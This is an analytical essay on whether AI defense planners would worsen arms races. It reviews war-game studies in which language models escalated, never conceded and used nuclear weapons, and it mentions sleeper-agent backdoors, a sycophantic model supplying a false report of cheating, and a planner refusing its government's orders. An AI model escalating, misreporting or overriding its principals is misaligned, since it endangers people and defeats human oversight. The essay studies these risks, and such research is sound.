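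Even a small saving in planning time can matter if it lets a government wait for evidence. Suppose satellites would reveal a rival's new defense four years before it was finished, and the response would take one year to plan and three and a half to build. Planners would have to start half a year before they saw anything, in response to a defense that might never be built. If AI cut the planning to a month, they could wait for the satellite evidence. Similarly, according to *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, McNamara's Pentagon planned to develop decoys far enough to deploy them "within intelligence lead times" if the Soviets built a defense. But a minister could also use the months saved to start building earlier and get ahead of the rival.

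Software has no comparable factory time. A military can distribute a new targeting program or a new way for drones to evade jamming within days, so planning and testing take up most of the cycle, and AI could shorten nearly all of it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* compares this competition to high-speed trading, in which automated systems have contributed to sudden "flash crashes". Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can halt rival armies. The main danger of competing in software is losing control in a crisis. This competition would lead to overbuilding only if each software update created demand for more drones or interceptors, which factories would again have to supply.

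### Reactions to forecasts

AI planners could also react to each other before anyone builds anything. In the starting case, a planner that expects its rival to have no weapons will recommend 40. If it then predicts the rival's response to 40, it gets 64. Its own best reply to 64 is about 78, the rival's reply to that is about 87, and further rounds approach 100. Human staffs went through such rounds over years, with real weapons, but an AI planner could finish them in an afternoon and recommend 100 at once.

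Two planners that did this would start the arms race they had imagined. Either would also request too many weapons if it overestimated the other's reaction. A planner that estimated both its own *a* and its rival's at 0.4 instead of 0.3 would request 200 weapons, and the rival's planner might take that request as proof that the estimate was right.

A government might also decide to stop if the same calculation showed that both sides would end with 100 weapons and the same balance they could have had at 40. McNamara did this by hand in 1966, when he compared expected deaths with and without a Soviet response. The Joint Chiefs told Johnson that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives, a benefit that would mostly disappear if the Soviets responded as McNamara expected. An AI planner could add such a comparison to every major request to correct the blind spot that Garthoff found in the old estimates.

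How well it would do so is uncertain. The comparison depends on forecasting what the rival will build if we build a given weapon, and the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems weaker at such conditional forecasts than at ordinary questions. The planner's instructions also matter. A planner told to keep retaliation certain could drop a program because of the rival's likely response, while one told to stay ahead could double the program given the same forecast.

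### Which coefficient AI would change

The strongest argument that AI would intensify the cycle is that it would raise *a*. A system that examines every satellite image will notice more of what a rival does, and each discovery can justify a response. In the stock-ordering experiment by Liu and colleagues, models also reacted more strongly than people to the latest round of demand. But those were older models ordering imaginary stock, and better information could equally lower *a* by showing that a feared program had stalled, as satellite photographs did for the missile gap. (Simulations in which models advise rival states offer more direct evidence about how they respond to each other.)

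Competition in speed could raise *a* for a different reason. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, who asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". A state might feel compelled to automate because its rival had, even if neither trusted the results. Work's question was about decisions in battle, and applying the same reasoning to a five-year missile plan is conjecture.

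AI might lower *m*, the restraint term, if it made weapons cheaper to design and produce, since a state could then afford more of them before the cost held it back. Cheaper planning alone would have less effect, because planning is a small part of what a missile costs. AI would affect *g* mainly through the instructions it was given. An order to maintain superiority over any possible rival makes a state build regardless of what its rival has, and an obedient planner would carry out that order every year until someone changed it.

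Spending data do not yet settle the question. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's test, under which military budgets grow by more than 10 percent a year in an arms race, compared with a normal 4 to 5 percent. It cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of its budget, and concludes that military competition in AI is not an arms race. That estimate is old, and it covers only spending on AI. The claim about AI planners concerns how many missiles and interceptors they would recommend, and there are no public data on that.

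### Missile defense again

Missile defense remains the clearest place to look for action and reaction. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defense, later named Golden Dome, against any adversary, including Russia and China. Earlier administrations had built limited defenses against countries such as North Korea and relied on the threat of retaliation to deter Russia and China.

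In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China condemned the plan as deeply destabilizing. Vladimir Putin had already described the kind of reaction McNamara expected. In 2018 he presented a new heavy missile, a hypersonic glide vehicle and a nuclear-powered cruise missile as Russia's answer to American missile defenses and to the 2002 American withdrawal from the treaty that had limited those defenses.

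These statements are weak evidence of causes, because a government can blame a rival for weapons it wanted anyway. China's arsenal had been growing for several years before the 2025 order, so Golden Dome cannot have started that build-up, although earlier American defenses may have contributed to it.

An AI planner in Beijing with orders to keep retaliation certain would face the problem McNamara faced in 1966. It would have to estimate how many warheads could get through a defense that did not yet exist, and Chinese factories might need years to make the warheads. If it assumed that every planned interceptor would be built and would work, it would ask for many more warheads than if it planned for the most likely outcome. An AI planner in Washington that took the larger Chinese force as given would then have reason to recommend more interceptors.

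## How current models behave when they advise rival states

In Richardson's model, the size of an arms race depends on how strongly each side's planners react to the other. Nobody can yet measure this reaction in AI planners at a real ministry, but researchers have had language models lead or advise rival states in simulations. Most of these experiments begin in a crisis, with each side already armed, so they show how models threaten, concede and cooperate. They give only indirect clues about how many missiles the models would ask for in peacetime.

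### War games with earlier models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in simulations with eight invented nations. Each nation had a short history and a set of goals. Some were content with the world order and others wanted to change it. In each game, a single model played all eight nations. On each of 14 simulated days, it chose up to three actions per nation from a list that ran from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a second model described the consequences. Games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

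All five models escalated in some way, and most did so even in games that began peacefully. The nations tended to build up conventional and nuclear forces against each other, and in rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. In some of their written reasoning, the models cited deterrence or the advantage of striking first.

This is the closest any of the experiments comes to showing nations arming in response to each other, but arming was only one kind of move in a two-week confrontation. The nations had general goals and no required number of weapons, so the results can't show whether they built more than they needed. Because the same model played every nation, any bias in its choices would appear on all sides.

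Two months later, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China. The game had two moves, 21 possible actions and no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. On the others, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only for the team's decision. A ministry that changed only the format of its request might therefore get different advice.

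### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three newer models against each other: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the players led two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had 1,944 warheads and the weaker conventional forces, and the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

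On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. Eight were concessions or withdrawals.

No model chose any of those eight, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up about 7 percent of choices. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in the area of the fighting. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation randomly made some nuclear moves more extreme than the player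 had intended.

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent backed down on the next turn after 27 percent of them and held steady or escalated after the other 73 percent. He concludes that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. But the 73 percent includes opponents that merely held steady, so the count supports only the claim that threats usually failed.

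### What the rules rewarded

The game's rules may explain much of this. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Neither side gained anything from mutual restraint. A side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded at least as much. Deaths and money did not affect who won. The models did not see the numbers assigned to the options, but they saw the result of every turn, so they could have learned that escalating gained territory.

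Under another rule, a threat to destroy cities gained little territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne intended this to preserve the line between conventional and nuclear war, but it also gave players a reason to cross that line, because their threats against cities could then gain more territory. It is unclear whether any model identified this incentive.

The briefings pushed in the same direction. One told the leader that backing down would make allies reconsider their commitments. Another warned that the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In this scenario, Gemini deliberately chose all-out war on the fourth turn. Claude, given the same inflated warning in a different game, noted that the intelligence had "significant gaps". It began by returning its forces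 to their starting positions and eventually won.

The rules can't fully explain the results, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against major cities within 16 turns. But neither copy of GPT-5.2 ever made a concession, although one slowly lost territory throughout.

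Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possibility is that they were playing to win a game in which conceding meant losing. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to rerun the crises with a score that rewarded a settlement.

### Deadlines

Deadlines changed the results dramatically. In nine of the games, the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. The records below leave out the three games that models played against themselves:

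| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, and its reasoning was that "there is no future turn to recover". It used a nuclear weapon and won. This made sense within the game, because an opponent could not retaliate after the final turn.

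Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the story, because the scenarios that threatened the player with annihilation or the overthrow of its government also had deadlines.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran a cleaner test. Two players repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either attacked. From best to worst, the outcomes for a player were attacking while the other did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Games lasted at most ten periods, but only some players knew that.

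A player who knows which period is the last should attack in it, because attacking is better whatever the other player does. If the tenth period is the last and both players expect an attack in it, restraint in the ninth gains them nothing, so they should attack in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. It doesn't hold when neither player knows which period is the last.

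GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games against a copy of themselves under each set of conditions. All 80 games with a known end led to war, compared with 65 percent of those with an unknown end. When the end was unknown but the players could message each other, the share fell to 42.5 percent. Adding a third player raised it to 81.3 percent. Chupilkin changed one condition at a time, so these results are much better evidence that a known deadline matters. But his players had nothing to build, and he warns against applying the results directly to states.

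Defense planners also work with deadlines. Team B's warning and the "window of vulnerability" each gave the United States a date by which it seemed to need new missiles. A model that becomes more forceful near a deadline might recommend buying more missiles to meet such a date. This is conjecture, and it may be wrong because a state that buys too little this year can usually buy more next year, whereas GPT-5.2 took its biggest risks when it had no turns left.

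### Arms control and the first bomb

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark comes closer to peacetime policy. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about crises and 75 about building, preventing or limiting nuclear weapons. They varied which real country was seeking advice and added sentences that changed the framing, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses. Every question was multiple choice, and the researchers shuffled the options each time.

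Four of the seven authors work for Scale AI, a defense contractor with a commercial interest in how officials see AI advice. The other three work for CSIS, a Washington research institute. The results don't make the models look good, though, and the team released its scenarios, prompts and responses so that others can check the results.

Models that were restrained in a crisis were not always cooperative about arms control:

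| Model | Chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in a crisis | Declined to cooperate on arms control | Gave the same arms-control answer in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 54% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20% | 53% | 57% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 8% | 41% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 69% | 86% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 72% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15% | 44% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10% | 48% | 49% |
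| Qwen3-235B | 16% | 52% | 63% |

GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the most forceful model in crises and also declined arms control most often. Gemini declined almost as often, though it was the most likely to choose no escalation in a crisis. Claude never chose to use a nuclear weapon, yet it declined arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A ministry that chose a model for its restraint in simulated crises could easily get one that often declines arms control.

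ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, and GPT-5.2 were the most cooperative, at 59 and 56 percent, but their cooperation was less stable than the refusals of Gemini and GLM. ERNIE gave the same answer in all five runs for fewer than half of the arms-control prompts. It also chose the second option 59 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 62 percent of the time, while Gemini and GLM showed no clear preference for either position. Shuffling the options largely kept this bias from distorting the totals, but some individual answers must have depended on the order.

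On average, the eight models declined to cooperate in 60 percent of cases when advising the United States, 63 percent for China and 65 percent for Russia, but only 28 percent for Brazil. The comparison with Brazil may be misleading, because states without nuclear weapons were not eligible for every scenario. Every model declined to cooperate every time when advising South Korea, which suggests that the country appeared in very few scenarios.

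The form of the questions probably made the models look less cooperative than they were. They could only accept an agreement or decline it. Jensen and colleagues repeated 17 of the prompts, three of them about arms control, with "None of the above" as an additional choice. Fourteen of the 24 arms-control answers took it, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A refusal in the main test may therefore often have been a refusal of the terms. Three prompts are too few to show how often, and a condition that the rival would never accept amounts to a refusal anyway. (Whether two advisers could find terms that both states would accept is a question about bargaining.)

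Every arms-control prompt also included an official's opinion. For example, the prompt asking whether Russia should join a ban on nuclear tests included the opinion that joining might give rivals an advantage in the long run. The researchers did not test the prompts without these opinions, so there is no way to tell how many of the refusals the opinions caused.

The models almost always advised states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. Even GLM, the least consistent on this point, did so 99 percent of the time. This is only limited evidence that the models would advise against overbuilding, because the researchers asked only about 43 states that have no nuclear weapons. Most such states have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to acquire any, and at least one of the prompts mentioned that building a bomb would violate the treaty. When ERNIE advised Japan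 against a bomb, it cited the treaty, the risk of a regional arms race and the protection Japan receives from American nuclear forces. The NPT sets no limit on the number of warheads the United States, Russia or China may have, so a model could oppose every new nuclear state and still recommend thousands more warheads for a state that already has them.

### From crises to force levels

No published experiment seems to let models advising rival states choose budgets, procurement plans or force levels over several years. Payne gave his players their arsenals, and none of the benchmark's answers let a model choose an arsenal's size. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares models with American university students in four simulations, including one about tension between the United States and the European Union over Greenland. It also offers a short list of economic, security and political moves.

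Behavior in a crisis is a poor substitute for such an experiment, because a leader who withdraws gives something up at once. Declining to buy a 1,001st missile when 1,000 are enough saves money and gives up nothing. The benchmark also suggests that a model's conduct in crises is a weak guide to its advice on arms control, so it is probably a weak guide to its advice on budgets too.

One could still argue that models which never back down would want a superior force before a crisis. In one of Payne's games, Claude cited its larger nuclear arsenal as a reason it could keep escalating. But Payne also reports that GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games against other models despite having the stronger nuclear force, because its opponents did not believe it would use the weapons. A planner that learned from those games might conclude that more warheads would not have helped. Neither argument is strong,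 because both depend on a game that rewarded escalation.

The inconsistency of the answers has a clearer implication for procurement, because a state can keep a weapon for decades after approving it once. Suppose that a model recommends a certain missile program in one of every five runs, and that a service asks it once a year. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one favorable answer within five years is

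1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent.

The service could get its missile even if the model usually advises against it. If the ministry ran the question five times each year and followed the majority, the chance of at least one recommendation for the missile in five years would fall to about 26 percent, and more runs would lower it further. Across all eight models in the benchmark, the five runs disagreed on about a third of the arms-control prompts. In crises, a model's five answers to the same prompt included both nuclear and non-nuclear options 24 percent of the time.

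A direct test of overbuilding would need a declared purpose with a known answer. Suppose that a state needs 400 warheads to reach their targets, that half of its force would survive a first strike, and that 80 percent of the survivors would get through. It then requires

400 / (0.5 × 0.8) = 1,000 warheads.

Researchers could have two models advise rival states on their forces every year for ten years, giving the models prices and other uses for the money. If the purpose and the odds stayed the same, any request that took a state above 1,000 would be overbuilding.

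The researchers could then give one state 100 extra warheads that could not threaten the other's force, perhaps because they were too inaccurate to destroy a silo. The other state would still need 1,000 warheads. If its model recommended 30 more that year, the reaction coefficient in Richardson's equations would be 0.3. The researchers could also change the instructions from "meet the requirement" to "be safe" and see how much the recommendation grew.

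Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same choices as the models, so their results can't show whether AI advisers would do better or worse than the human planners they might replace. Finding out would require giving defense analysts the same test.

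## Whether states advised by AI could agree to stop

The AI planners of two rival states could both calculate that another round of building would make neither state safer and still recommend it. McNamara made this calculation about missile defense in 1966, and the arms race went on. An agreement can end an arms race only if it makes restraint the better choice for each side, and smarter advisers might not make such an agreement easier to reach.

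*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces human labor in them. It considers methods of aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "not sufficient" to prevent this. David Duvenaud, a co-author, wrote in an online discussion that even fully aligned AI representatives "won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems in our favor". These are problems in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each party does better by not cooperating.

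Duvenaud's example was a group of local governments in a literal arms race, each using an artificial general intelligence (AGI) as its diplomat. An AGI is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The diplomats might end the race, but they might also enter "precommitment races", in which each side hurries to bind itself to a demand before the other can. Governments with less sophisticated diplomats might refuse a complicated power-sharing deal because they feared it would eventually leave them powerless. Duvenaud was not certain of his claim, which he thought depended on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

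Another participant in the discussion thought that corrigible AI, which accepts correction, would solve the problem. On this view, a corrigible system works as an extension of its user, so people who had one would become more capable instead of losing control. A related objection is that an AI truly aligned with someone would find a way to keep that person out of such traps. Duvenaud replied that this depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If it is hard, he wrote, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

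### The build-or-restrain game

A simple game shows how two loyal advisers could do that. Each year, two states decide whether to build more missiles or to restrain themselves. Building costs a state 2, in any unit of national welfare. A state that builds alone also gains an advantage worth 5, and its rival loses 5. If both build, the advantages cancel out and each has only the cost. One state's results are as follows:

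| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 0 | −5 |
| State builds | 3 | −2 |

An adviser loyal to this state will recommend building, because building improves the state's outcome by 3 whatever the rival does. The rival's adviser reasons the same way, so each state gets −2 when both could have had 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither adviser has made a mistake, and a more intelligent one would give the same advice. An adviser would recommend restraint only if it weighted the rival's gains and losses more than 60 percent as heavily as its own state's, and few governments would consider such an adviser loyal.

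Other rivalries may have different payoffs. A state with enough warheads to deter an attack might gain little from a lead but still fear falling behind. Suppose that building alone brings an advantage worth only 1, while the state left behind still loses 5. A state that builds alone then gets −1, so each state does best by doing what its rival does. Each adviser would recommend restraint if it were at least 75 percent sure that the rival would restrain itself. Better information could end this race without a treaty, but not the race in the original game. A state might also want only safety and wrongly believe that its rival wants a lead.

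### Repetition and verification

States make these decisions year after year, so they can punish cheating later. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, is optimistic because it expects the few leaders who matter to face a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which allows stable cooperation. It also expects truthful AI to warn them of danger and help them coordinate.

Suppose that each state restrains itself until it catches the other building, and then builds forever. Suppose also that each values next year 90 percent as much as this year. A cheater gets 3 a year until its rival catches it, and −2 a year after that. If catching it takes *k* years, cheating does not pay as long as

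0.9ᵏ ≥ 0.6.

This is true for four years but not for five. If leaders valued next year only 70 percent as much as this one, perhaps because they expected a war or an election defeat, the rival would have to catch them within a year.

Imperfect verification can still deter cheating. At the 90 percent valuation, a constant one-in-six chance each year of catching a cheater is enough. False alarms do more damage. Suppose that inspectors also have a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly accusing an honest state, and that such an accusation permanently ends the agreement. Inspectors would then need about a 29 percent chance each year of catching a real cheater, and an agreement that every state honored would have only a 36 percent chance of lasting 20 years. States could forgive some accusations, but that would also make cheating less risky.

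Repetition makes agreement possible but does not make it likely. Building forever is also stable in the repeated game, because neither state gains by stopping alone. In Chupilkin's experiment, most games between models ended in war even when the players did not know which period was the last. The calculation assumes that the victim of cheating can recover. If a cheater could gain a permanent lead, perhaps by finding a way to destroy all its rival's missiles, the threat of later punishment would not deter it.

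*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is also about leaders who might lose all control or even die. Those leaders would have a much stronger reason to cooperate than leaders who were wasting money on missiles, because a rich state can afford that waste for decades.

### What each side keeps secret

States that negotiate limits seldom reveal how well their weapons work or the smallest force they would accept. McNamara had to guess how many American deaths Soviet leaders thought they needed to threaten. Some governments are becoming more secretive. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron planned to enlarge France's nuclear arsenal and said in March 2026 that France would stop publishing its size.

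AI could help a state estimate what its rival is hiding. It could also act as a go-between that receives both sides' secrets and reveals only whether a deal is possible. Suppose one state would accept a common limit of 800 to 1,200 warheads, and the other would accept 1,000 to 1,500. The go-between could propose 1,100 without telling either state the other's range.

But an adviser loyal to one state has a reason to misreport. The state that prefers a low limit might claim it could accept no more than 1,050, and the other might claim it could accept no fewer than 1,150. The go-between would then find no overlap, and both states would lose a deal that honest reports would have produced. More skillful bargaining on both sides doesn't remove this risk.

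Better monitoring could also make some states less willing to accept limits. A system that can count a rival's mobile missiles may also be able to find them in a war. A state that hides its missiles to protect them from a first strike would therefore have reason to obstruct the monitoring a treaty needs. The quality of a rival's targeting software would be a new secret, because satellite photographs can't show it.

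### Promises that a state can break

Even if both states want an agreement now, either may want to leave it later, and no court can force a great power to stay. In 1993, the United States and Russia signed START II, which would have eliminated ICBMs with multiple warheads. They never implemented it, and Russia withdrew in 2002 (Outlook India, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together*, 2026).

AI might make promises more believable by letting a rival read the rule behind a decision. Suppose each state leaves the decision to build to a program that the other can inspect. The program decides not to build if the rival's program is identical to it, and builds otherwise. If both states use this program, each gets 0. If one state switched to any other program, its rival would build and the state could do no better than −2, so neither has a reason to switch, even if they play the game only once.

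This works only if the program controls the decision. A government could show inspectors one program and order its missiles through another office, or change the program after the inspectors left. If the planner is loyal, the president can end its restraint with a new order, so it gives other states no more assurance than the president's own promise would. A planner could bind the state only by refusing such an order, but then it would lack the obedience that makes an AI adviser safe for its own government.

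In another comment, Duvenaud imagined a government whose AGI had muddled instructions about world peace and domestic interests, while factions competed to rewrite those instructions. A rival that read them could not be sure they would stay the same for the life of a treaty.

Inspectable rules can also make threats more believable, which could start a precommitment race. Suppose two states are dividing a combined limit of 2,000 warheads, and one publishes a program that rejects any share below 1,200. If the other would rather have 800 than an unlimited race, it should give in, so each state wants to publish first. If both publish such programs at once, their demands total 2,400 and they can't agree. Human diplomats can make the same mistake, but they usually have time to consult their capitals before a position becomes fixed. AI advisers that could draft and publish a binding rule in minutes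 might leave much less time. This is conjecture, because no state has tied its force levels to a program.

### Fear of cheating

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. To verify these limits, each could inspect the other's nuclear bases up to 18 times a year. Outlook India reports that the pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further, so each side had to rely largely on its own intelligence.

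AI could flag unexpected construction in satellite images, which would replace some of what the inspections provided. But a photograph of a closed silo doesn't show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so states would still need inspectors to verify some limits.

A state that wanted to cheat could also use AI, either to schedule movements between satellite passes or to design more convincing decoys. Even if neither side cheated, their systems might disagree about ambiguous evidence. And if a ministry wanted to leave a treaty, a sycophantic model could give it a false report of cheating as an excuse. The two states could guard against disagreements and false reports by agreeing in advance on the images, the software and neutral wording for the questions, then running the analysis together.

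Limits on AI planners would be much harder to verify than limits on missiles. Missiles need factories and test flights, while a model is a set of files that staff can copy to another building. Inspectors could use a digital fingerprint to check that a particular computer holds the approved model, but that would not rule out a different model somewhere else.

Inspecting a model's behavior might not be enough either. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and other institutions trained models to misbehave only when a certain trigger appeared, and safety training often failed to remove the behavior. A rival could fear a similar trigger in any model it had not trained itself. Counting the weapons that AI planners recommend is more practical than monitoring the planners.

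### Arms control after New START

New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and says it received no answer. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that the United States wanted a "better" agreement that included China. According to the newspaper's source, the two governments were not discussing the matter by August.

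China has long resisted joining nuclear arms control talks. Kang writes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and that China wants them to make substantial cuts first. Russia wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons.

The American, Chinese and Russian leaders held their countries' first three-way summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they set no date for the dialogue and did not mention a treaty to reduce their arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kang adds that Xi Jinping proposed a mechanism for communicating in a crisis.

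Such declarations can come before real limits. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* notes that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, two years before they agreed to eliminate a category of missiles. At Reykjavik in 1986, they discussed eliminating all nuclear weapons, but the talks broke down over American plans for missile defense.

These events are some evidence that coordination is not easy just because only a few people have to agree. Three leaders met in Shenzhen and accepted no limits. Faster drafting would not have helped much with Russia's earlier offer, because it only required both countries to keep to numbers they already had.

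AI might be more useful in the dispute with China, where the hard part is deciding who gives up what, and when. A common limit of 1,000 warheads would require the United States and Russia to give up more than 4,000 each, and would leave China room to add several hundred. An adviser could search for a schedule of small cuts, each conditional on proof of the last, so that no government risked much at any step. Leaders would still have to want the result. (When Jensen and colleagues gave models a fixed agreement to accept or decline, the models often declined.)

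### Rules for military AI and threats of sabotage

Most proposals for controlling military AI deal with how weapons are used rather than how many are built. In 2023, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. The same year, the United States launched a political declaration, which is not legally binding, on the responsible military use of AI. At Shenzhen, Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed guardrails for AI were good. A state could follow any of these rules and still let an AI planner recommend thousands of unnecessary missiles.

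In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project through cyberattacks or, in the extreme, strikes on its data centers. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If every government expected sabotage, none would gain by racing ahead.

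Their proposal concerns the development of very powerful AI and would not limit missiles. It might even increase demand for them, because data centers would become targets, and a planner ordered to keep its own country's AI running would have reason to ask for more air defenses. The threat of attack also works only if each side can see what the other is developing and agrees on what would justify an attack. States that feared sabotage would try to hide their data centers, which would make any agreement on AI harder to verify.

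### When smarter advisers would help

The build-or-restrain game gives a rough answer to Duvenaud's question about the cost of coordination. Each state is better off by 2 a year under mutual restraint than under mutual building. If monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 1 a year, through spending or secrets given away, the required chance of catching a cheater doubles from one in six to one in three. If it lowers the payoff by 2, an agreement isn't worth having. AI that reduced this loss without exposing hidden missiles could therefore make an agreement worth signing when it otherwise wouldn't be.

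AI advice would most help two governments agree to stop building weapons if both mainly feared falling behind. Both would need advisers that reported doubtful evidence honestly, and each would have to trust its own adviser to understand the deal. If one side's adviser were much more capable, the other side might refuse good terms because it could not check them.

Smarter advisers would help much less if either government wanted superiority. A loyal adviser could tell its leader that the rival would match every new missile, as McNamara told Johnson. If the leader still wanted to stay ahead, the adviser would have to look for a lead that the rival could not match. The rival's adviser would have good reason to expect this.

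## Defense AI companies as a source of procurement pressure

A government that wants restraint, and whose AI planner tries to serve it, will probably still buy that planner from a company that earns more when military budgets grow. Cold War contractors had the same interest, but they sold weapons to officers who did their own planning, whereas an AI company might sell both the weapons and the planner.

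### Contractors, services and legislators

Contractors, armed services and members of Congress often supported the same weapon for different reasons. The contractor wanted the sale, the service wanted the weapon, and the legislator wanted jobs in the district. They didn't need to conspire, and each could sincerely believe the country needed the weapon. President Eisenhower warned of the influence of this "military-industrial complex" in his 1961 farewell address.

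In *Why We Buy the Weapons We Do* (1973), the political scientist James Kurth found that the few large production lines for military aircraft and missiles usually got a major new contract at about the time the old one ran out, and that the new weapon tended to resemble the old one. He called this the follow-on imperative. Lockheed's missile division, for example, went from the Polaris submarine missile to Poseidon, and Boeing went from the early Minuteman models to Minuteman III. Both newer missiles carried several warheads, so the orders that kept these lines busy also added warheads while the number of missiles stayed the same.

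Chance would produce some follow-on contracts. Suppose that eight production lines compete, and that the Pentagon gives one major contract a year to a line picked at random. The chance that a particular line gets one in the year before or the year after its old contract ends is

1 − (7/8)² ≈ 23 percent.

Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a pattern as regular as Kurth's, but there are other innocent explanations. A company with an idle factory can afford to bid low, and weapons wear out on a fairly predictable schedule. McNamara justified Poseidon as a response to the Soviet missile defense he expected. The government also did not rescue every company. Eugene Gholz, another political scientist, studied Curtiss-Wright, a leading aircraft maker in the Second World War. It sought Cold War contracts, but the government let it drop out of the aircraft business.

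Keeping a production line open can also be sensible. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* urges Congress to consider a possible "brain drain" before it closes shipbuilding and aerospace lines, because skilled workers who leave are hard to get back. To keep its production line open, a country that expects to need bombers in ten years might reasonably buy a few before it needs them. But a company with no such justification would make the same argument.

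### What the AI companies sell and spend

The main awards to AI companies are ceilings, the most that the government may spend under an agreement. Pentagon and company announcements give these figures:

| Company | Award | Ceiling | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Army agreement combining more than 120 purchasing actions, up to ten years | $20 billion | March 2026 |
| Palantir | Army agreement combining 75 contracts, up to ten years | $10 billion | August 2025 |
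| OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic | AI prototypes for national security | $200 million each | June and July 2025 |
| Scale AI | Army research and development | About $100 million | 2025 |

These companies gain from different decisions. Anduril makes drones and missiles as well as the software that connects them, so it gains when the military requires more drones. Palantir sells software and would profit from a larger software budget even if the number of weapons fell. The AI laboratories mostly sell access to models.

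OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Lobbying reports list the subjects a company raised but don't break down spending by subject, so they don't show how much went to seeking defense contracts.

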